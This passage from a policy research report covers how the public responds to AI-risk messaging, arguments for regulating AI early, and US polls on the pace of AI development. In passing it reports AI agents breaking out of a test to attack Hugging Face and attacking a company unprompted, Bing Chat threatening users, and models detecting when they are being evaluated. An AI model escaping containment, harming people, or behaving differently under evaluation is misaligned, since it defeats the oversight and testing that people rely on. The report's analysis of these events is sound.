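Hoes and Gilardi's findings are consistent with this test's results because the two studies measured different things. A headline about extinction can make someone think the danger is greater, and a message about jobs can still give them a stronger reason to sign a petition. In both studies, participants gave more weight to harms close to everyday life.

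### Why the extinction messages scored badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The authors say they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Other studies and parts of their own paper allow a rough check of the explanations.

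The idea that people avoid thinking about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend their existing beliefs and push the message away. But in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read extinction headlines rated AI as more dangerous, rather than playing down the danger as the theory would predict. Mentions of death don't always put an audience off either. Participants in Trippenbach's focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had used chatbots and died by suicide, and Trippenbach and colleagues see this as a reason why messages about children work. They also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, mobilised the public. Avoidance can't be the whole explanation, though it might still stop people from acting on a danger they believe in.

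Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. One argument is that this bias leads people to expect AI to improve slowly, so they don't see why regulating it is urgent. If so, telling them that a breakthrough is close should alarm them more. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, tested this with job loss rather than catastrophe. They told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Some may not have believed the date, and people may react differently to extinction. Still, the result counts against the idea that a better sense of AI's speed would make warnings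 work.

Jobs was the strongest theme in the message test, yet Menon and Zhang found that telling people AI would soon threaten jobs didn't alarm them. One possible explanation is that people pick messages they already agree with, so the winning message may reflect an existing worry without strengthening it.

The third explanation, that people need a link to their own lives, has better support. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a distant risk affects them personally. In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Some participants instead read an expert-written story about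 the same policy issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

Writing about themselves made participants feel the risk was closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.) The effect on policy views was less consistent. Compared with the expert's story, personal writing raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. The second experiment also used more detailed policy questions, which may explain some of the difference.

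A warning can work even when readers have no experience of the danger, since almost nobody has lived through an attack on satellites. A writer can make the danger feel somewhat closer by describing what would happen to the reader's phone, commute or hospital. That works for an AI disaster that people survive, such as a long power cut. It is harder for extinction, since there is no life afterwards to describe. But Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test AI risk, and they didn't randomly vary how close the danger felt, so something else about the writing may have changed people's views.

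### Messages about the people behind AI

Between July 2022 and March 2023, FrameWorks Institute ran three online experiments with 7,867 participants to test its advice to talk about the people and companies behind AI. Participants read one of 32 messages for at least 30 seconds, except for the control groups, which read none. With that many messages, each group had only about 225 people.

Some messages worked as intended. One said that people choose the data, build the system and interpret its results, and another added that those people's biases affect what AI does. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans was 4% lower than in the control group after one message and 6% lower after the other. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 2% after a message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases, and by 6.5% when the message also mentioned powerful people.

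The experiments support FrameWorks' advice on explaining bias, but none of the messages warned of a catastrophe. All three surveys asked about support for policies, such as independent audits of data, but the results the institute publishes to back its recommendations are about understanding of AI, not support for policies. The institute treated any p-value below 0.05 as significant and describes no adjustment for the number of comparisons. With 32 messages and several outcomes each, some of the significant results are probably due to chance.

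The timing also limits the findings. In March 2023, few people had used ChatGPT for long, and the Statement on AI Risk was two months away. The claim that AI depends on humans at every stage would be harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when agents attacked a company without anyone ordering them to.

### Before and after an evening at Harvard

A full discussion might affect people's views more than a headline, which takes seconds to read. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections in a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

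Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people the researchers could match across both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine gave a higher estimate afterwards, six gave a lower one, and 54 didn't change theirs. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

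The study had no control group, so the talk may not have caused the whole rise. People who have just heard a talk arguing that AI is dangerous may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the matched group overstates the change. The audience had chosen to attend, and its starting estimate of about 50% was far above the 16% average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

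The largest changes were among people new to the subject. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised it and one lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so the discussion may have affected how much people thought they had known beforehand. But Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment. Personal stories about science funding changed the policy views of people who knew little about it and had almost no effect on the others. Warnings probably have the most effect on people who haven't heard the argument before.

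### Who gives the warning

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who run AI companies, and listeners may doubt their motives. A former technology executive called such warnings "part fundraising" in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), while the head of a consultancy said some executives see them as an expression of genuine concern.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In these "dial tests", participants registered their reactions while they listened to a message. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's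 warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which the firm reports had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer saw the dangers as implausible.

This is weak evidence that an incident persuades people better than a chief executive does. Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August script, for instance, acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The groups are still useful because they met after the summer's incidents became known, while the other message studies all came earlier. They suggest that extinction may have scored low in October 2025 partly because there was not yet a real case to point to.

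Most participants in the July sessions hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack beforehand, and many were horrified. National polls barely moved, and the sessions make inattention a more likely explanation than the September Reuters/Ipsos poll does, though news of the attack may have spread between the sessions and that poll. Participants also supported the six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures, such as a required "kill switch", than "more regulation" in general.

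In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources Americans said they trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, while a fifth of adults trusted nobody. But trusting a source doesn't necessarily mean being persuaded by it. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that it made little difference whether a message about AI's environmental effects came from a scientist or a journalist. The content mattered more. Negative messages raised support for regulation, and positive ones lowered it.

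Agreement among experts may persuade people more than any single messenger does. In two experiments, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that telling people about a scientific consensus raised support for beneficial uses of AI. That result doesn't directly apply to warnings of catastrophe, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A better test would randomly attribute the same warning to a chief executive, an independent scientist or a politician from the reader's own party.

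It is unknown how long any of these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi let no one take part in more than one of their studies, FrameWorks let no one take its survey twice, and the Harvard audience answered for the second time right after the event. The share of Americans who think AI could endanger humanity has stayed near six in ten since 2023 despite repeated warnings, which could mean that each warning's effect fades or that most persuadable people have already heard one. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing a warning to a random half of a panel and questioning everyone again a month later.

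## The argument for making rules before AI is entrenched

On September 16, 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told members of the US Congress at a closed briefing that they had about a year left to put safeguards around advanced AI. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had invited him (Cumhuriyet, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*). Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the technology's risks (Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026).

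Hinton said that many researchers now expect superintelligence in "only a few years", down from earlier estimates of 30 or 50. He gave Congress a shorter deadline of one year, presumably because laws take time to write and because he thinks people could lose control before superintelligence arrives. He told reporters that AI already designs better AI, and Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports his view that people could find AI hard to manage if it keeps growing at its current pace. The one-year figure is a judgment, and experts disagree widely about timing. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that some experts thought the most severe risks were decades away, while others expected society-scale harm within months.

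The case for early rules is older than modern AI and doesn't depend on a particular date. It has three premises: some harms can't be undone, control gets harder as people, firms and states come to depend on a system, and an industry's political power grows with its revenue. If all three are true, a government that waits for proof of harm will have to act when rules are hardest to pass and may no longer help, so it should make rules before it has that proof.

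### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. He added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

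Campaigners often cite the dilemma as a reason to act early, but it equally implies that early regulators won't know what to regulate. Collingridge wanted societies to make decisions they could correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. That means keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and choosing technologies whose faults people can find quickly and fix cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost".

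Genus and Stirling write that Collingridge associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He had in mind projects such as nuclear power stations, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. AI data centers fit this description well. He also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals race to perfect the same technology instead of trying alternatives.

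### Harm that cannot be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would also be irreversible, and far more harmful. A government that waited to learn from any of these harms would be too late to prevent it.

The economic argument for caution about irreversible decisions comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows what preserving it is worth. Because people can develop a preserved wilderness later but can't restore a developed one, the chance to learn more gives preservation extra value.

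Suppose a dam is worth 10 if a town builds it now and 9 if it builds in five years. The valley that the dam would flood has a 30% chance of being worth 30 and a 70% chance of being worth nothing, so it is worth 9 on average. If the town had to make a permanent decision today, it would build the dam. But if it waits and learns the valley's true value, it can build in the 70% of cases where the valley is worthless and preserve the valley in the rest, for an average of 15.3 (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 30). Holding back a dangerous AI system could be valuable for the same reason, provided that researchers learn something useful in the meantime.

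Most technological harms have left time for correction. Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies have a good record of controlling dangers they first let grow. For example, they put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cleaned up the exhaust. Many of the AI harms people worry about, such as lost jobs and biased software, can also be corrected after they appear, though the correction can come too late for the people already harmed.

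Parson counts catching up as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly. The record he cites therefore supports patience about ordinary harms but is little evidence about catastrophic ones.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows whether AI can cause irreversible disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of such a disaster isn't meaningful, because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and reply that a clean record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

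Bommasani and colleagues also argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. But physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. The comparison shows that people can predict harm without experiencing it, but not that anyone can do so for AI.

### How control gets harder

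Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones. In 1985 the economist Paul David illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, which suited early typewriters and survived because typists had learned it and offices had bought machines to match. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a technology with a small early lead can take over a market even when a rival would have served people better in the long run. He called this lock-in. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that path dependence is especially strong in politics, where people organise their lives around a law or an agency and then defend it.

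AI could become entrenched in the same way. A hospital that uses an AI system to schedule operations may at first keep its old method as a backup. After some years, the staff who knew that method have left, other software relies on the system, and switching it off means cancelling operations. The hospital can still technically stop using the system, but doing so has become so disruptive that managers will tolerate a good deal of risk before they do.

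However, a technology's survival doesn't prove lock-in, since people may keep it because it works. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's example, arguing that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. Companies can also update software much faster than a utility can rebuild a power station. Bommasani and colleagues argue for early action, but even they acknowledge that developers can test frontier AI in isolation and have more control over its deployment than the internet's designers had over the internet.

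The attack on Hugging Face weakens the point about isolation, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Quick updates are also less useful when the problem is people's reliance on a system rather than its code. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Mint describes, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. That would help if people could do without the system for a while, but would do much less for a hospital with no backup.

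Parson also distinguishes new technologies from new kinds of harm. Regulators do fairly well with a new technology if it causes damage in a familiar way, because they can measure the pollution or energy use without understanding the invention. They do worse when scientists discover that a product already in wide use causes a new kind of harm, as with the chemicals that destroyed stratospheric ozone. By that reasoning, governments can deal with AI-assisted fraud using much of what they know about fraud. An AI system that works against its operators would be a new kind of danger, so the argument for making rules early is more convincing there.

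### Money and political power

A technology gains defenders as it spreads. Parson describes regulators trying to catch up with products that have already "accreted economic and political interests" committed to their use. A large company can afford more lobbyists than a small one, and it can also fund research, advertise to voters and warn that a new rule will eliminate jobs.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, the tobacco industry used its wealth to drown out independent research on smoking and lung cancer when important decisions were pending, and weaker federal rules then preempted stronger state ones. Casper and colleagues see a similar risk in AI, where technology companies pay for or carry out much of the research that regulators would use. They cite a study that found a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for or taken money from a big technology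 company.

But greater revenue doesn't always bring more political success. As an industry grows, so does the number of people it harms or annoys, and those people vote. Parson finds that supporters of environmental controls often lose the first round or two and then gain the advantage. The damage becomes harder to deny as production grows, and engineers show that the controls are affordable. For example, car makers were already rich when governments made them reduce exhaust pollution.

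Governments may also find it easiest to act after a frightening accident, however large the industry is by then. Hinton called the attack on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl", and a survivable accident of that kind could create support for rules that early arguments never would. Relying on this is risky, because the first serious accident may not be survivable, and politicians may fail to act even if it is.

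The evidence for this premise is thinner than for the other two. Tobacco and fossil fuels are well-known examples because those industries delayed action on real dangers. To measure how much an industry's wealth delays rules, researchers would also need to count the wealthy industries that failed to stop them. Power may affect the content of a rule more than whether it passes, since a large company can afford to comply with a rule that its smaller rivals can't.

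The argument for making rules early does not depend on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying there is no risk that superintelligence is coming. She worries instead about the people who control the technology. A government that comes to depend on AI for surveillance could also be hard to dislodge, so there is a reason to set limits early even if she is right.

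### Whether to wait for evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, later argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues collected these statements and argue that requiring such evidence before making new rules makes the evidence harder to get.

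They argue that the missing evidence will not appear by itself. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Lawyers advise firms against writing about dangers because an opponent could use the documents in court. Dangers that are hard to measure also attract less research than those that fit a standard test.

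Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with similar calls from opponents of action on tobacco in 1965 and on climate change in 1990. The resemblance is real but proves little, because people also ask for more evidence about dangers that turn out not to exist, and people rarely remember those cases. Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Ignorance about AI can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require reports from developers now.

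The two sides are closer on process rules than their slogans suggest. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and his coauthors called for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The following year he was a lead writer of the California report, which recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. An early disclosure law commits a government to much less than an early ban on superintelligence.

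More evidence has arrived since the veto. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The attack on Hugging Face followed in 2026. This evidence makes it harder to dismiss the danger as purely hypothetical, but nobody has yet observed the mass casualties that Lofgren's letter was about. Requiring them as proof would mean waiting for the harm that a preventive rule is meant to avoid.

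If Hinton's deadline is right, reporting duties alone would be too slow, because a government would have to read the reports, agree on a response and pass another law. People who think the danger is a year away will want immediate limits on development, while those who think it is distant can support process rules and wait.

### What it costs to act early or to wait

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. An early rule costs 10 and prevents the harm. Waiting costs nothing unless the danger is real, and the chance of that is 10%. If it is real, a late rule costs 70, because firms must rebuild systems they already depend on. The late rule also fails half the time, with a loss of 500. The average cost of waiting is therefore

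0.1 × (70 + 0.5 × 500) = 32

Acting early costs 10, so it wins. It wins for any chance of danger above about 3% (10 / 320 ≈ 0.03).

This assumes that a government can drop the early rule for free once it proves needless. If the government can't repeal it, and the needless rule costs a further 40, the average cost of acting early is 46:

10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46

Waiting now costs less than acting early. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, could cut the further cost from 40 to 10. Acting early would then cost 19, which is again less than waiting.

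| Policy | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Average cost | Acting early wins if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then make a late rule | 320 | 0 | 32 | – |
| Early rule, free to repeal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3% |
| Early rule, impossible to repeal | 10 | 50 | 46 | 14% |
| Early rule with a sunset clause | 10 | 20 | 19 | 6% |

Rules can become entrenched, just as technologies can. Companies hire compliance staff, officials build careers around enforcement, and firms that can afford to comply may defend a rule because it keeps out competitors. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) studies when to adopt environmental policy, first with a two-period model and then with a fuller one in which the damage cannot be reversed and the money spent on the policy cannot be recovered. The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs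 and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage, which favours less protective policy.

That finding may not carry over to AI, because it depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is 50,000 instead of 500, an early rule that nobody can repeal is worth having at any chance of danger above about 0.2%. Someone who puts the danger at 1%, the most common answer in the Rethink Priorities poll on extinction, should wait if the loss is 500 but act if it is 50,000, even at the risk of being stuck with a useless rule.

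This is also why critics are suspicious of the argument. A large enough loss can justify almost any rule against almost any danger, and the answer then depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. The calculation can't settle that dispute, but it can help show which facts would change the decision.

One of those facts is whether the early rule works. Regulators who don't understand a technology may control the wrong thing. Even with free repeal, the early rule must work at least 56% of the time to beat waiting if its failure means suffering the full loss of 500. If the government can still add the late rule after the early one fails, the early rule needs to work only 31% of the time.

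### The fear of losing to China

The most common objection in Washington to slowing down is that China would build superintelligence first. In the calculation, an American rule would then not prevent the harm, because it would come from China instead. If China would go ahead regardless and its systems were just as dangerous, a strict American rule could fall well below the 56% it needs.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that the danger threatens China too, which gives its government a reason to agree to limits. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that "giving up on international policy prematurely is a loser attitude". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants American companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while their government negotiates with China. Critics of the AI race compare it to the nuclear arms race, in which each side's fear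 of the other made both less safe.

Two governments that face the same danger still won't reach an agreement unless each believes it could catch the other cheating. But the objection is much stronger against some rules than others. The United States could lose its lead if it paused frontier development and China didn't, whereas a duty to report accidents would take engineers away from other work for a few days and give a rival almost no advantage.

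### Internet security and nuclear power

The California report's main example of harmful delay is internet security. The US Department of Defense built the network for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by 1976, when one article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974 with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day.

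Bommasani and colleagues recount that the courts punished Morris but nobody repaired the weaknesses his program had exposed. Commercial users then built on the same foundations, and the chance to secure them passed. This is the sequence Collingridge described, except that experts knew about the danger early and nobody acted on it.

The cost of the delay is uncertain. The report says that the missed opportunity costs the United States millions of dollars a year, but also that consumers lose an estimated 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. The two figures can't measure the same thing. It is also unclear what rule would have worked in 1976. Strict security requirements might have prevented some crime, or they might have kept the network small. People still bank and shop online, which suggests that entrenched insecurity has been expensive but bearable.

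Clear cases of an early rule that did harm are harder to find, partly because people rarely count the benefits they never received. The closest is civilian nuclear power, where regulators and engineers adopted strict precautions early on without fully understanding how accidents would happen. Parson considers the result a success but says the system may be too cautious and include controls that are ineffective or too expensive.

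The alternative to nuclear power was often coal. According to figures Parson cites, Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal plants caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the only large commercial reactor failure in the United States, is not expected to kill anyone. If safety rules raised the price of nuclear power and led utilities to burn more coal, the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

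Parson doesn't estimate how many reactors the rules prevented, and public fear and construction costs would have held the industry back anyway. The low number of deaths could mean either that nuclear power was safer than people feared or that the precautions made it safe. Effective early rules look needless afterward because the disasters they prevent leave no evidence.

The two cases together count against any general principle about when to regulate. Known weaknesses in the internet would have been cheaper to fix at the start. With nuclear power, fear of one danger may have left people exposed to another that killed more of them. An early AI rule could do the same if it delayed a medical treatment or pushed users towards a less careful foreign company.

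### Rules that expire, wait for a trigger or gather evidence

In the 1970s, molecular biologists restricted their own research early and relaxed the restriction later. They paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because experts disagreed about whether the new organisms could spread catastrophically. They resumed the work after assessing the risk and tightening laboratory safety. Parson notes that public funding and a small, close-knit group of researchers made this unusually easy. He also acknowledges that the assessment may have been little more than a formality before the researchers took a risk that happened to turn out well. Frontier AI also has few developers, but most are private companies competing with one another.

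Sunset clauses build a similar second decision into law. A rule with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents must win a vote to remove it. This helps end rules that have outlived their purpose, but it can also end useful ones, because the vote comes after the industry has grown. In the worked example, a 41% chance that a needed rule lapses before the danger appears raises the average cost of a rule with a sunset clause from 19 to 32, the same as waiting. So the more someone fears the industry's future power, the less they should rely on sunset clauses.

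In the United States, some laws with sunset clauses have expired and others have become permanent. The federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it passed, when Congress didn't renew it. But in 2006 Congress made permanent most of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that were due to expire. A sunset clause forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a law, but they may not consider the decision carefully.

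Parson would let technically competent agencies tighten, loosen or redraw controls as they learn. This would avoid a single all-or-nothing vote, but it would move power from elected legislators to experts. Some people in Stone's British focus groups wanted experts to have this kind of authority.

A triggered rule takes effect only when an AI system crosses a threshold. The threshold can be the amount of computing power used to train a model, the number of users, or a measured capability, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. Computing power is easy to count but is a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, though much harder to measure. Several companies already use capability triggers voluntarily. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks.

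The value of a trigger depends on the tests behind it. Suppose that writing a triggered rule and running the tests costs 2. If the danger is real and the tests detect it, the rule takes effect at a cost of 10 and prevents the harm. If they miss it, society is left with a late rule and an average cost of 320. With tests that detect 80% of real dangers, the average cost is

2 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 320) = 9.2

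That is less than half the cost of the early rule with a sunset clause. Ignoring false alarms, the triggered rule costs less as long as the tests detect at least about half of real dangers.

Today's tests might not reach even that level. Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, which could lead testers to underestimate what the models would do in use. A trigger tied to a model's release can also come too late, as it would have for the attack on Hugging Face. A threshold written in fixed terms goes out of date. Parson points out that scientists easily got around clumsy legislative bans on cloning, and he puts AI among the technologies that are hardest to define. The California report therefore recommends that officials be able to change both the metric a threshold uses and its value.

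Reporting requirements burden developers less than other rules do. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence without restricting what companies can build. They include registering frontier models, publishing risk assessments, documenting shutdown procedures, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents promptly. In February 2025, before California passed SB 53, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for studying AI.

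Opponents worry that such duties will burden developers and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. They also argue that officials would adopt stricter rules only if the information persuaded them that the rules were necessary. The second answer is less reassuring than it sounds because officials can misread reports or react to one dramatic incident, but keeping the information from them would make mistakes more likely.

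Better information can also make waiting less dangerous. If incident reports raised a late rule's chance of success from 50% to 70%, the average cost of waiting in the worked example would fall from 32 to 22. A reporting duty that cost less than 10 would then be worth adopting, even for someone who opposed every other early rule. This would work only if a regulator read the reports and had the power to act on them.

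## What the public says about urgency and slowing down

Pollsters rarely ask about the argument for making rules before AI is entrenched. On timing, they mostly ask whether AI is developing too fast, whether the government should act now, whether developers should slow down, and whether they should stop. People can hold one of these views without the others. For example, someone may think AI is developing too fast but oppose a slowdown because they expect China to carry on, or may want a law against AI fraud now without objecting to the speed of development. All the polls on these questions discussed here come from the United States.

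### "Too fast"

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

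News reports often treat the view that AI is developing too fast as support for slowing it down. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those 60 and over thought the technology "should be slowed", but AP-NORC had asked about the pace of development. Conversely, the headline of AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) is about pace, but the poll it covers asked how businesses should develop AI.

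Several other pollsters have asked about the pace of AI development. The Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks American attitudes to AI, did so in 2023. The more recent results come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), two polls that YouGov ran for *The Economist* three weeks apart (YouGov (2026) and YouGov (2026)), and a January poll by Fox News (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact figures for the Fox News poll. The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

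| Poll | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | No opinion (%) | Too fast, among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49 | 30 | 2.5 | 19 | 60 |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59 | 33 | 6 | 2 | 60 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 | 75 |
| YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | 71 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 71 |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 74 |
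| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 65 |

Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" rose slightly between two YouGov polls taken three weeks apart. The share among all respondents fell by 6 points, but the later poll had about 12% undecided, while the earlier one recorded no undecided answers. Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share saying "too fast", but Pew had far more undecided people and far fewer who said "about right". Some people who say "about right" probably have no view, and would say so if the poll allowed it.

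The Sentience Institute and Pew polls give the best comparison over time, because both had many undecided respondents. The share saying "too fast" was 14 points higher in 2026 than in 2023. Fox's poll doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because it asked about the use of AI rather than its development. So dissatisfaction with the pace has probably grown since 2023, while belief that AI could endanger humankind has stayed about the same. The summer's attacks by AI agents don't seem to have increased dissatisfaction much, since Pew found 63% in February and AP-NORC found 64% in September.

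The gap between the parties may have widened. In YouGov's June results, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the shares were 76% and 54%. By then President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, which may have influenced Republicans. Differences between the two pollsters' methods could also account for part of the change.

People can say AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular remedy. In March 2026, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but this doesn't show that they thought it was too fast, and some may have been pleased.

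### Acting now

In mid-May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Forty percent said it was extremely urgent and 37% said very urgent. The poll is the clearest evidence that Americans want their government to act soon, and it predates the summer's incidents.

Fox's question didn't specify what the government should do, so a voter who wants Congress to block state AI laws could call that urgent too. But most of the demand is probably for more regulation, since most Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that summer that the government had done too little. Fox's question also didn't mention any downsides or ask people to rank AI against other problems, so it doesn't measure how much they would give up for quick action.

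Many voters who want AI regulation doubt the government can do it well. In Fox News' January poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. If that figure still held in May, when 77% considered regulation urgent, at least 40% of voters held both views (77 + 63 − 100 = 40). RealClearPolling reports the January poll as showing that voters think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate. But Fox's write-up treats pace and confidence as separate findings, and people can lack confidence in the government for reasons unrelated to speed. RealClearPolling also cites a fall in confidence from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026 as evidence of growing doubt, but a 3-point change is within the margin of error for polls of this size.

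### Slowing down

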